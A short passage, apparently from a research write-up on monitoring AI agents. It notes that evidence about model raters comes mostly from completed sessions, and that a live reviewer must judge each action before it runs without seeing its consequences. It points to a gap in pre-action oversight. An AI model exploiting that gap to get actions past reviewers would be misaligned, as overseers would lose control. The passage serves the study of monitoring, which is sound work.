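Even the claims with direct evidence rest mostly on complete sessions, which the models rated after the agent had finished. A live reviewer has to rate an action before it runs, without seeing the consequences that made a complete session easy to rate.
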